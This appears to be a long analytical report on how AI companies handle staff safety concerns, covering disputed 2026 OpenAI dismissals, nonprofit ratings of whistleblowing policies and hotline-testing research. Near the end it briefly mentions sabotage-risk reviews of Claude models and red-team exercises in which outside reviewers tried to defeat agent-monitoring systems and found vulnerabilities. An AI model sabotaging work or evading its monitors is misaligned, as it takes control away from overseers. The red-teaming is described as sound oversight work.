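OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and he claims he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. A court might want to compare how OpenAI handled his case and the 2026 dismissals. According to Zvi, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly what he had done to lose his job, whereas the three people dismissed in 2026 say it never told them in writing.

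### Who could get the evidence

A lawsuit would be the most powerful way to get this evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and make managers testify. It is unclear whether any of the three has sued or complained to an agency. Even if one has, arbitration or attorney-client privilege could keep some of the evidence private.

OpenAI's board could act sooner through its Safety and Security Committee, which was among the recipients of the researchers' letter. The committee could ask an outside lawyer to examine the records and publish a short conclusion without revealing the secrets. Readers would have to trust the lawyer, but they would learn more than they can from the company's statements.

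House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas ask some of the right questions in their letter. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they ask what the three shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal. They also ask whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The answer could make the comparison with other staff possible.

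But individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer, while committees can issue subpoenas. OpenAI replied on 31 August to an earlier letter from Casar, but the lawmakers say it left out the warnings that two employees had sent executives about poor monitoring. The Next Web noted in August that only one request to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack had a committee's backing. Casar's party will control both chambers from January, so a committee could take up his questions then.

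### The claimed chilling effect

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on". OpenAI answers that safety debates happen there every day and are often "highly critical".

The claim is plausible, but so far it depends on second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company. Zvi observed in October that nobody at OpenAI had commented on the dismissals. Fear would explain the silence, but so would ordinary caution about discussing why colleagues lost their jobs. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence, especially if OpenAI had asked the same questions before September.

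Staff could also become more cautious even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, because they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help the remaining staff whichever account is true, and OpenAI could publish them without discussing the dismissals.

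## Ratings made from public documents and company surveys

Two nonprofits have tried to compare AI companies' safety-concern channels without being able to inspect them. AIWI rates how much a company publishes about its channel. The Future of Life Institute scores the quality of the policy, using public documents and companies' survey answers. The Institute reports scores to one decimal place, but its top three companies are so close that small scoring choices determine which comes first.

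### AIWI's three levels

AIWI uses three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy, perhaps with a contact address and a general promise not to retaliate. AIWI considers this insufficient because it gives outsiders nothing to evaluate.

At Level 1, policy transparency, the company publishes its full policy, including who may report, what they may report, how the company investigates and when reporters will hear back. AIWI also looks for an appeal process and a clear statement that the policy gives people enforceable rights.

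Level 2 is outcome transparency. A company might publish how many reports it received and resolved, how many reporters complained of retaliation, and what share of them left the company afterwards. AIWI also wants to know whether staff understand and trust the channel and, ideally, what an outside auditor concluded about it.

The levels measure only disclosure, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures showing that most of its whistleblowers were unhappy. This is sensible, because marking companies down for bad figures would encourage them to publish none.

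In AIWI's table, OpenAI is the only company at Level 1, because of its 2024 policy, and no company has reached Level 2. The policy has no appeal process, which is on the Level 1 list, but AIWI treats the list's items as examples, so a company can apparently reach Level 1 without meeting all of them.

The table was made before Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic would be hard to place in the table because the published policy is redacted and the company's broader misconduct policy is still private.

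### The campaign for publication

At a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill in July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign demanding that AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI asked for at least Level 1.

Some companies were supportive, but one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. The company's name and objections aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it thought the campaign described it unfairly. One company's reaction is also weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

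The best argument for publishing whistleblowing policies is that applicants could compare them before choosing an employer, and legislators could see which gaps need a law. Shareholders also have an interest. AIWI notes that Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm, has called on Google to have its whistleblowing policies reviewed.

AIWI also argues that good reporting systems benefit the companies that run them. It cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, which found that firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This finding supports having a channel people use, but it doesn't show that publishing the policy helps. Well-run firms may also simply receive more reports and face fewer lawsuits.

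A comparison of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands is more relevant. According to AIWI, the comparison found stark differences in the quality of their systems and ranked Google among the bottom three. Google came first in the Future of Life Institute's index that winter. The two results could both be right if AI companies generally have weak systems or if the two exercises measured different things, but readers can't tell which without Google's full policy.

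No company appears to have publicly argued in detail against publishing its whistleblowing policies. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That argument concerns what employees might reveal, so it doesn't apply to publishing the policies.

Meta came closest to giving a reason for keeping its whistleblowing policy private. When the Future of Life Institute asked about this in 2026, Meta answered that its personnel can read the policy and that its Code of Conduct summarises it for everyone else. The summary leaves out important details, including the limits on anonymous reporting.

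Companies could more reasonably object that cautious lawyers may remove a policy's most generous promises before publication, which could leave staff with a weaker policy than the private one. There is no evidence that this has happened at an AI company, but the risk is a reason to compare the published version with the one staff used before.

AIWI acknowledges that even a published policy may not prevent informal retaliation. One respondent to its anonymous survey of AI insiders expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using an official channel.

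### How the Future of Life Institute scores a policy

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades leading developers twice a year on many aspects of safety. It has three indicators on whistleblowing, which cover how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

For the second indicator, the Institute gives each company 0 to 10 points on 29 criteria. It took most of them from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, an international standard for whistleblowing systems and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce. It groups them into five domains:

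- **Reporting channels** (8 criteria), such as who may report, whether they can stay anonymous and whether they can bypass senior executives
- **Protections** (7), such as confidentiality, a ban on retaliation and exceptions to nondisclosure agreements
- **Investigations** (5), such as an impartial recipient, an acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months and a right to appeal
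- **Governance and quality assurance** (5), such as staff training, measures of effectiveness and outside certification
- **AI safety provisions** (4), which protect reports about breaches of a safety framework, about misleading evaluators or the public, and about weak risk management, as well as reports made to AI safety bodies

A company gets 0 on a criterion if the Institute finds no information about it.

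The survey supplies much of the information that isn't public. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), 16 of the 34 questions were about whistleblowing, and most were multiple choice. Companies could link to public documents to support their answers but didn't have to. They knew that the Institute planned to publish the responses, which gave them some reason to be careful, since employees could notice a false answer.

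OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI completed the whistleblowing section for the Winter 2025 edition, while Z.ai skipped it. Meta was the only one of the five American companies not to respond to the survey, according to Fortune (2025).

In that edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2, xAI 1.0 and Alibaba 0.5. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The scores don't reflect the policy Anthropic published in December 2025 or OpenAI's January 2026 revision.

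### How the weighting decides the order

Each overall score is the average of the five domain averages, so each domain counts for a fifth. There are half as many AI safety criteria as reporting-channel criteria, so each AI safety criterion has twice the effect on the overall score.

The table below shows the Winter 2025 scores recalculated from the individual criteria. The last two rows show the scores if the AI safety domain is left out, and if all 29 criteria count equally.

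| Winter 2025 | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 7.4 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Protections | 5.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Investigations | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Governance and quality assurance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| **Average of the five domains** | **4.9** | **4.8** | **4.7** | **2.2** |
| Without AI safety provisions | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
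| All 29 criteria equal | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

Google leads under the Institute's own weighting, but OpenAI leads under both alternatives, and by a clear margin when the AI safety domain is left out.

That domain is worth keeping because a hotline designed for fraud may not help someone whose company has skipped a safety test. But it is hard to see why it should count for a fifth of the total rather than a tenth or a third. The top three are best treated as roughly tied. The gap between them and Meta is more reliable because it remains under all three weightings.

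One survey answer may have kept OpenAI out of first place. The Future of Life Institute asked companies which of five kinds of concern their policies explicitly covered. Anthropic and Google selected all five, but OpenAI didn't select misleading communications about AI to regulators, evaluators or the public. OpenAI scored 0 on the matching criterion, while Anthropic and Google each scored 8. With an 8, OpenAI's overall score would have been 5.2.

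OpenAI may have lost those points for answering cautiously. Its 2024 policy already let staff report violations of the law, and misleading a regulator is often illegal, so the policy would have covered at least some of these reports.

### Credit for policies that outsiders couldn't read

Anthropic scored 0 for accessibility in Winter 2025 because its policy wasn't public, but it scored 10 for the range of people the policy protected and 9 for the policy's AI safety provisions. At the time, the public could read only a short outline of three reporting channels, so most of the detail behind the two higher scores must have come from the survey.

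The Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic's answers may well have been accurate, but a rating that used only public documents would probably have put Anthropic below Meta.

The index also gives companies little reason to publish. Accessibility is one of eight criteria in one of five domains, so raising Anthropic's score on it from 0 to 10 would have added only 0.25 to its total, much less than filling in the survey was worth.

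Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that companies had made some improvements, citing Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy. That transparency consisted mostly of answering the Institute's survey. Google said in its answer that the policy was public and gave a link to its Code of Conduct, but the Institute recorded that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy and gave it a 2 for accessibility. The Institute was right not to accept Google's answer, since the code is only a summary and Google also mentioned several internal policies.

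The Institute was less consistent about deadlines. One company chose the most demanding survey answer available, claiming to acknowledge reports within 7 days, send updates within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. It also claimed to let people who reported concerns go to both company leaders and regulators if it missed a deadline. The answer appears to be Google's, because the Institute mentions investigation timeframes only when describing the details Google supplied.

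Yet Google scored 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months. If the Institute had accepted Google's answer and given it 10 for both, Google's overall score would have been 5.6. The Institute may have doubted a claim it couldn't check against a public document, but it gave Google 10 for protecting former employees, suppliers and several other groups, even though the published Code doesn't promise to protect all of them.

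OpenAI contradicted itself in its survey answer on external disclosure. The survey asked whether a company's policy protected staff who went to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose "Full" protection, then added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws, a category that excludes journalists and civil-society groups.

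The Institute nevertheless gave OpenAI 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. This mistake is dangerous because an employee who relied on the score might call a journalist and lose her job. The Institute lowered the score to 5 in its next edition, although OpenAI's answer and note were the same. Even 5 is hard to justify, since OpenAI's January 2026 policy lists leaking to the media as an example of misconduct.

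### The Summer 2026 edition

The latest known edition came out in July 2026 and covers evidence up to 3 June. It adds Mistral and takes account of the policies from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | Winter 2025, published | Summer 2026, published | Summer 2026, recalculated | Summer 2026 without AI safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
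| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Anthropic's first place seems to depend on an arithmetic error. The Future of Life Institute gave Google 10 on all four AI safety criteria but printed 9 as the domain score. The correct average would raise Google's total to 5.8 and put it back in first place. OpenAI still comes first when the AI safety domain is left out.

Google's scores also cast doubt on the method. Google appears to have answered the whistleblowing section of the new survey with "No changes since last year", and its Code of Conduct hasn't changed since January 2024. But 11 of its 29 scores changed, including those for confidentiality (from 2 to 8), protecting people who handle reports (from 0 to 8) and appeals (from 0 to 5).

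The Institute may have read the old evidence more carefully, or found new evidence elsewhere. It doesn't appear to publish a reason for each score, so outsiders can't tell. If a company's score can rise by 0.7 without an obvious change to its policy, a 0.3 difference between two companies means very little.

Some of the new scores look wrong. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0, although its January 2026 policy offers this through the Integrity Line. Its score for protecting reports to outside safety bodies and regulators about AI risk also fell from 10 to 0, even though the new policy names more public authorities than the old one. If the Institute restored both scores, OpenAI would score 6.1 and rank first.

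Anthropic's score may also be too low. The company scored 0 on whether it has a separate channel for reports about senior executives, although staff can take a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. That arrangement doesn't cover every executive, but it should earn some credit.

Using surveys can also perversely reward companies for keeping their policies private. Anthropic scored 10 for protecting disclosure to the media when its policy was private, but its score fell to 0 after it published the policy, probably because the Institute could now see that the text didn't promise this protection. Google has kept its policy private and still scores 10.

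Meta's score more than doubled after it returned the survey. Most of the increase came from the AI safety provisions, where its score rose from 0 to 7.5. Meta told the Institute that it was developing protocols for staff to report catastrophic dangers and breaches of its current safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Those reports would go to Meta's Chief AI Officer, among others.

The Institute gave Meta 10 for protecting reports of framework breaches even though the protocols for such reports were still unfinished. Meta's existing policy may already cover them, but the score gives readers the impression that a complete system is in place.

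OpenAI's improvement on deadlines is better supported, since anyone can read the new policy. Its scores for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months both rose from 0 to 10. But those deadlines apply only to misconduct reports, so two perfect scores are too generous for an index about AI safety.

AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish their policies, supported the Institute's research on policy quality. This support gives the Institute useful expertise but means the two organisations' ratings aren't fully independent of each other.

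### A high score from one sentence

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, uses narrower evidence. It scores twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, including one on speak-up culture. Overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere.

Microsoft reportedly scored 75% for speak-up culture based on one quoted sentence about its existing reporting channels. OpenAI, whose reporting rules are in a separate policy, scored 25%.

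The study assesses whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and it warns that documents may not reflect what companies do. Microsoft's score therefore shows that its framework contains much of what the researchers were looking for, but not whether its engineers feel free to speak up. The same wording would earn little in the Future of Life Institute's index, which assesses deadlines, appeals and many other details, but the index doesn't cover Microsoft.

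SaferAI's ratings are easier to check than the Future of Life Institute's because SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, along with a suggestion for improvement. A reader who thinks a score of 75% is too generous can read the quotation and decide for herself. If the Future of Life Institute published the same details, readers could quickly find out why OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting.

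### Counting past retaliation cases

The Institute's third indicator is about what companies have done. It covers documented whistleblowing cases, nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements, leaks, departures over safety, and whether leaders welcome dissent. The Institute describes best practice as no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months and a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. It advises giving recent evidence twice the weight of older evidence, so that companies benefit from reforms.

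This indicator has no numerical score. Expert reviewers read the list of cases along with other evidence on governance, decide for themselves how much each part should count, and give each company a letter grade for the whole area. In Summer 2026, Anthropic got a B for governance and Google DeepMind a C-, although their whistleblowing policies scored almost the same. Google's longer list of disputes may have lowered its grade, but the difference could equally be due to the companies' different structures.

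The Future of Life Institute lists several cases involving Google. Its Winter 2025 edition added William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director who claims his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor for misconduct, including frequent intoxication at work. The next edition added Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee in Britain who said Google retaliated after she reported a manager for sexual misconduct. Google later dismissed the manager, but a judge rejected all three of Woodall's claims, and the Institute included the ruling in its entry.

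Neither case was about AI safety. They may still offer some evidence of how Google treats people who complain, but they are weak evidence of what would happen to a researcher who reported a skipped test.

DeepSeek and Z.ai, by contrast, have no known cases, but this does not show that their staff are safer. Google is much larger, and employees in Britain and the United States can bring public claims that journalists then report. A dispute at a smaller Chinese company might never reach the press. The Alibaba case became known because the employee's accusation spread widely on Chinese social media.

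The number of cases would be more useful if it were adjusted for how many people each company employs and how easily they can sue. Even then, a company could have a clean record because its staff were too frightened to challenge it. The Institute considers few public leaks a good sign because they suggest that companies deal with concerns internally, but few leaks could also mean that staff are afraid to speak.

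Reviewers can partly correct for this by looking at how a company responded to each case. They learn more from Alibaba's dismissal of the woman who complained than from the complaint itself. Disputed cases are harder to judge. The Summer 2026 edition notes that OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination, and the Institute doesn't say whether it considers the dismissal retaliation.

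OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers after the evidence deadline for that edition. The next group of reviewers will have to decide how much weight to give the dismissals while the company and the researchers still disagree about the reason.

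## Hotline tests, published counts and reviewers with inside access

These ratings are based on what companies write about their channels, so a hotline could have been out of order all year without changing any of them. To find out whether a channel works, someone has to try using it, publish figures on how often staff use it, or look at what happens to the reports.

### An experiment on 250 hotlines

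In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of nearly 250 American companies by sending each company four invented inquiries about possible misconduct. About a fifth of the companies had a fault that made reporting harder, such as a disconnected phone line, and about 10% did not reply in time.

He describes the method in more detail in an earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018). He drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized listed firms. Bigger firms are more likely to have a compliance department, so his results probably make hotlines look better than they are on average. He kept the companies' names secret.

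Compliance officers helped Soltes make the inquiries realistic. One asked whether a company could lend its car park to a school at the request of a city council member who had a child there and might influence the company's zoning. Another was about someone holding back invoices, and the other two were about harassment and discrimination. Soltes sent them through web forms or by e-mail, in random order over two months, and checked for a reply about two weeks later. He gave up on filing by phone because the people who answered recorded the same report in such different ways.

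Soltes called the phone lines and checked the web pages. He found 12 kinds of obstacle, including e-mail addresses that bounced and links that led to the wrong page. At one company, the employee who answered told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Another company's anonymous line accepted e-mails only from identifiable company accounts. Reading either company's policy would not have revealed these faults. Soltes couldn't test 19 companies, in some cases because their contact details were behind a login, so the real share with obstacles may be higher.

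More than 90% of the companies replied in time, and Soltes concluded that people exaggerate when they claim that firms routinely ignore reports. But the replies weren't always consistent. Forty-six companies answered the car park question without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no.

A company can also reply promptly to a report without investigating it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. The manager wrote that before 2014, nobody adequately investigated the allegations they could have acted on. Staff later found that at least seven calls over two years had pointed to the same scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. A proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

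### Testing an AI company's line

Outsiders could easily repeat the simplest part of the experiment, which is checking that a hotline works. OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta all publish contact details for theirs, so anyone could call or open the page. When Soltes called, he asked whether he could report anonymously, said he would call back and hung up. Anthropic has redacted the name of its hotline provider, so a current employee would probably have to check that one.

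Sending an invented inquiry is harder to justify. Lawyers at Soltes's university worried about fraudulent misrepresentation, which means knowingly making a false statement that leads someone to act and suffer a loss. So he wrote about things that might happen, using words such as "suppose", and avoided saying outright that he was an employee. He also agreed not to name the companies, in case a bad result hurt their reputations. A test of AI companies would be much less useful without names, because readers would want to know which company's hotline had failed.

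An outsider would also struggle to write a convincing report about a safety test without knowing how the company runs its tests. A false alarm about a dangerous model could distract safety staff from a real concern.

A company could avoid most of these problems by agreeing to the test. Its board could hire a tester without telling the compliance team when the inquiries would arrive. An employee who knew about the test could ask through the anonymous line, "Is a team allowed to launch before a required test has finished?" The tester would record how long the answer took, whether it was correct, and whether anyone tried to find out who had asked.

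At OpenAI, this kind of hotline test would also show whether Compliance treats a skipped test as misconduct or as a safety concern, which the company's policy doesn't specify. Anthropic has promised internal and external reviews of its reporting policy, and a hotline test would fit well into one of them.

Soltes suggests that law enforcement could test hotlines too. American prosecutors can treat a company more leniently if it has an effective compliance programme, and he thinks the FBI could call the company's hotline before prosecutors decide. California could try something similar with the channels that SB 53 requires, though it would probably need help from a covered employee.

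### Busy hotlines and later lawsuits

In an article on the website of NAVEX Global (2018), a company that sells hotlines, researchers wrote that many leadership teams had a "goal" of receiving no hotline reports. They pointed out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the line or by making them uncomfortable using it.

The best evidence that a busy hotline can be a good sign is Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which found the link AIWI cites between more reports and fewer fines and lawsuits. Their 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an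 average user and a fairly heavy one, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, which fits the theory that reports help managers fix problems early. They argue that if reports mainly reflected how bad a company's problems were, companies with more reports would face more lawsuits. They also found no evidence that heavier use of internal hotlines leads to more reports to regulators.

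But these findings can't show that the reports caused the drop in lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable and, among larger firms, tended to be better governed. Measuring lawsuits after the reports makes it less likely that the lawsuits caused the reports, but a common cause such as good management could still explain both the higher hotline use and the drop in lawsuits.

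These companies also differ greatly from a frontier AI developer. They were publicly traded, and the reports were about subjects such as theft, harassment and accounting. Many reports about model safety at an AI developer might reflect a healthy culture or a lot of unsafe models.

### How many reports to expect

The newest large benchmark, NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record. NAVEX sells hotline services, so it has a commercial interest in presenting busy hotlines as healthy, and its figures cover only its own customers.

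The median also depends on which organisations are included. Morrison (2026), in *Benchmarking*, notes that NAVEX counted only those with 10 or more reports. At the median rate, an organisation with 300 employees would receive about five reports and be left out. It would need at least 3.3 reports per 100 employees, twice the median, to be included. The benchmark therefore provides very little information about small organisations that receive few reports.

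The average across all NAVEX customers, which together have about 77 million employees, is different again, at roughly 3.1 reports per 100 employees. NAVEX also found that organisations recorded more reports if they tracked every route, including concerns raised outside the hotline and web form. An AI company that logs conversations with managers will therefore appear to receive more reports than one that counts only hotline reports.

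In NAVEX's data, the median case took 28 days to close in 2025, up from 21 the year before. An engineer who reports a concern nine days before a model launch shouldn't expect an ordinary hotline investigation to finish in time.

### What a year without reports would show

Suppose an AI company has 300 safety staff who report at a rate of 1.5 per 100 people a year, slightly below NAVEX's median. They would file 4.5 reports a year on average. If reports are independent and arrive at a steady average rate (a Poisson model), the chance of a year with no reports is *e*<sup>−4.5</sup>, or about 1%.

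Most of those reports would probably be about something other than models. If 5% concerned model safety, the expected number would be 0.225 a year, and the chance of having none in a given year would be about 80%.

The 5% is an assumption, and there is no good figure to replace it. Mitratech's *Global Focus on Hotline Program Management Intensifies as Workplace Risks Shift* (2026), from another vendor, puts AI in the same category as privacy and cybersecurity, and 69% of the reports in that category are about privacy violations. As a rough comparison, Soltes cites a NAVEX finding that fewer than 2% of hotline reports were about accounting, auditing and financial reporting, even though American law effectively requires listed companies to have an anonymous route for accounting concerns. Safety staff might report concerns about models much more often, because they work on models.

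| Reports counted | Expected in a year | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 4.5 | 1% |
| Model safety, if it makes up half of reports | 2.25 | 11% |
| Model safety, if it makes up 5% | 0.225 | 80% |
| Model safety, if it makes up 2% | 0.09 | 91% |

A year with no reports would be strong evidence that these 300 people don't report at the typical rate. It wouldn't show whether they were afraid, didn't know about the hotline or settled everything with their managers.

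An outsider could learn almost nothing from a year with no reports about model safety. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the channel works, with an expected 0.225 safety reports a year, or that nobody dares to use it for safety concerns. After a year without a safety report, the probability that nobody dares would rise from 50% to only about 56%. It would take more than 13 years without one for the chance of this happening at a working channel to fall below 5%.

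Real reports also come in clusters. One rushed launch might prompt five people to report in the same week, and then several years might pass with no reports. Years without reports are therefore more common than the Poisson model predicts for the same long-run average.

An anonymous survey would make the count much easier to interpret. If 20 of the 300 said they had a serious safety concern that year and the channel had received no reports, the company would know that people were avoiding the channel or dealing with their concerns elsewhere, and could ask them why.

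The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes counts of the safety allegations it receives about individual nuclear plants, so readers can compare plants over several years. A rise could mean that a plant has become less safe or that its workers no longer trust its internal channel. California's annual reports under SB 53 may be less useful for such comparisons because they may not name the developers.

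### The 95% figure on retaliation

AIWI quotes a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figure that 95% of retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally. Readers can't tell from this how risky internal reporting is without also knowing what share of all reporters used internal channels.

Suppose 1,000 people raise concerns and 20 of them suffer retaliation, 19 of whom had reported internally first. The risk of retaliation for each reporting route depends on how many of the 1,000 chose it.

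| Reported internally first | Retaliation among them | Retaliation among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 950 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 980 | 1.9% | 5.0% |

The first row uses a real figure for the share. Soltes cites the SEC's 2018 finding that 83% of people who reported to its whistleblower programme had already raised the concern internally. If that share were right, reporting internally first would be about four times as risky as going straight outside.

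The share is probably too low because it leaves out everyone who reported internally and never contacted the SEC, many of whom had no reason to because their company fixed the problem. Including them would raise the share and make internal reporting look safer. But some of the people missing from the SEC's figures may also have suffered retaliation, so the 95% could change too. A fair comparison would follow everyone who raised a concern and record who suffered retaliation.

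People still have a good reason to be careful about reporting internally. A company can't deliberately punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and it may never learn of a confidential tip to a regulator.

Companies' own findings on retaliation are also hard to interpret. In 2025, NAVEX's customers confirmed 16% of retaliation reports, compared with 44% of reports overall. Many of the complaints may have been mistaken, but retaliation is hard to prove, and the employer decides whether its own managers retaliated. If an AI company announced that it had confirmed no cases of retaliation, readers would still need to know how many people had complained of it.

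### What METR asked Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. The nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). During the review, METR asked Anthropic whether there had been any employee whistleblowing about the report or the documents it relied on.

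Every outside reviewer should ask this question. METR could have found the evidence convincing without knowing whether an employee had told the hotline that some of it was wrong. But the question didn't cover reports about other models or safeguards, so even a full answer wouldn't show how often staff used the channel.

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft internal review, sample data from alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's capabilities. METR also interviewed key employees. The internal documents it lists don't include records from the reporting line, so checking Anthropic's answer would have been difficult. Whoever answered METR could also have been wrong in good faith, because only a few people receive reports from the line.

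Anthropic has continued to share unpublished material with METR. METR used some in its March review of the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and received more for its May review of part of the February Risk Report (METR, 2026).

The 2025 review also suggests how a company could publish information about its channel without exposing anyone. METR compared the public version of the sabotage report with the original, confirmed that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately, and judged whether they were justified. A reviewer could check a public summary of staff reports against the originals in the same way. AIWI wants Anthropic to report regularly on the channel's use, as it did informally for METR.

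### Three weeks inside, and the Hugging Face review

Outsiders have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The reviewers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, and METR published accounts of the work in March and October 2026.

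These exercises tested the monitoring of AI systems, so they are not evidence about how either company treats its staff. But both companies let outsiders attack an important internal safeguard and tell the public that it had flaws. Testing a hotline would take much less time and reveal fewer secrets.

The review of the Hugging Face attack was closer to the subject of staff concerns. OpenAI let Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, examine records for METR. Those records can help explain an attack, but they don't necessarily show whether employees had foreseen the danger.

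The two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring did so by e-mail, so a reviewer who read every Integrity Line report could still have missed their warnings. To find such warnings, a reviewer has to ask staff what they told their managers, and staff have to feel safe answering.

### What embedded evaluators would need

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could learn much more about a safety-concern channel than METR could from written answers, but only if they can speak to staff privately and inspect the reports it receives.

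OpenAI's November agreements let four assessors talk to some of its staff, but that doesn't by itself entitle them to meet anyone without a manager knowing, or to read Compliance's files. Anthropic's rule on sharing information with METR should make conversations easier, but an employee might still keep quiet about a complaint if her manager had arranged the meeting.

The evaluator should therefore choose whom to meet and keep the names from the company. Only six people, including the engineer, know that someone stopped the biological tests halfway. If the evaluator interviewed 30 people and asked them all the same questions, the company would find it much harder to work out who had mentioned the tests.

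Reading the reports raises a similar problem, because someone who reported in confidence may not want another outsider to know. The EU's directive generally requires her explicit consent before anyone beyond the authorised staff learns who she is. The company could remove names and let the evaluator publish only totals and general findings, but a detailed description of a test might still identify her.

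If another firm hosts the hotline, the evaluator could also compare the host's count of reports with the company's to find any that had gone missing. She could then pick some closed cases at random and check what the investigators did. At ADT, where nobody had adequately investigated the fraud reports before 2014, even a small sample would probably have exposed the problem.
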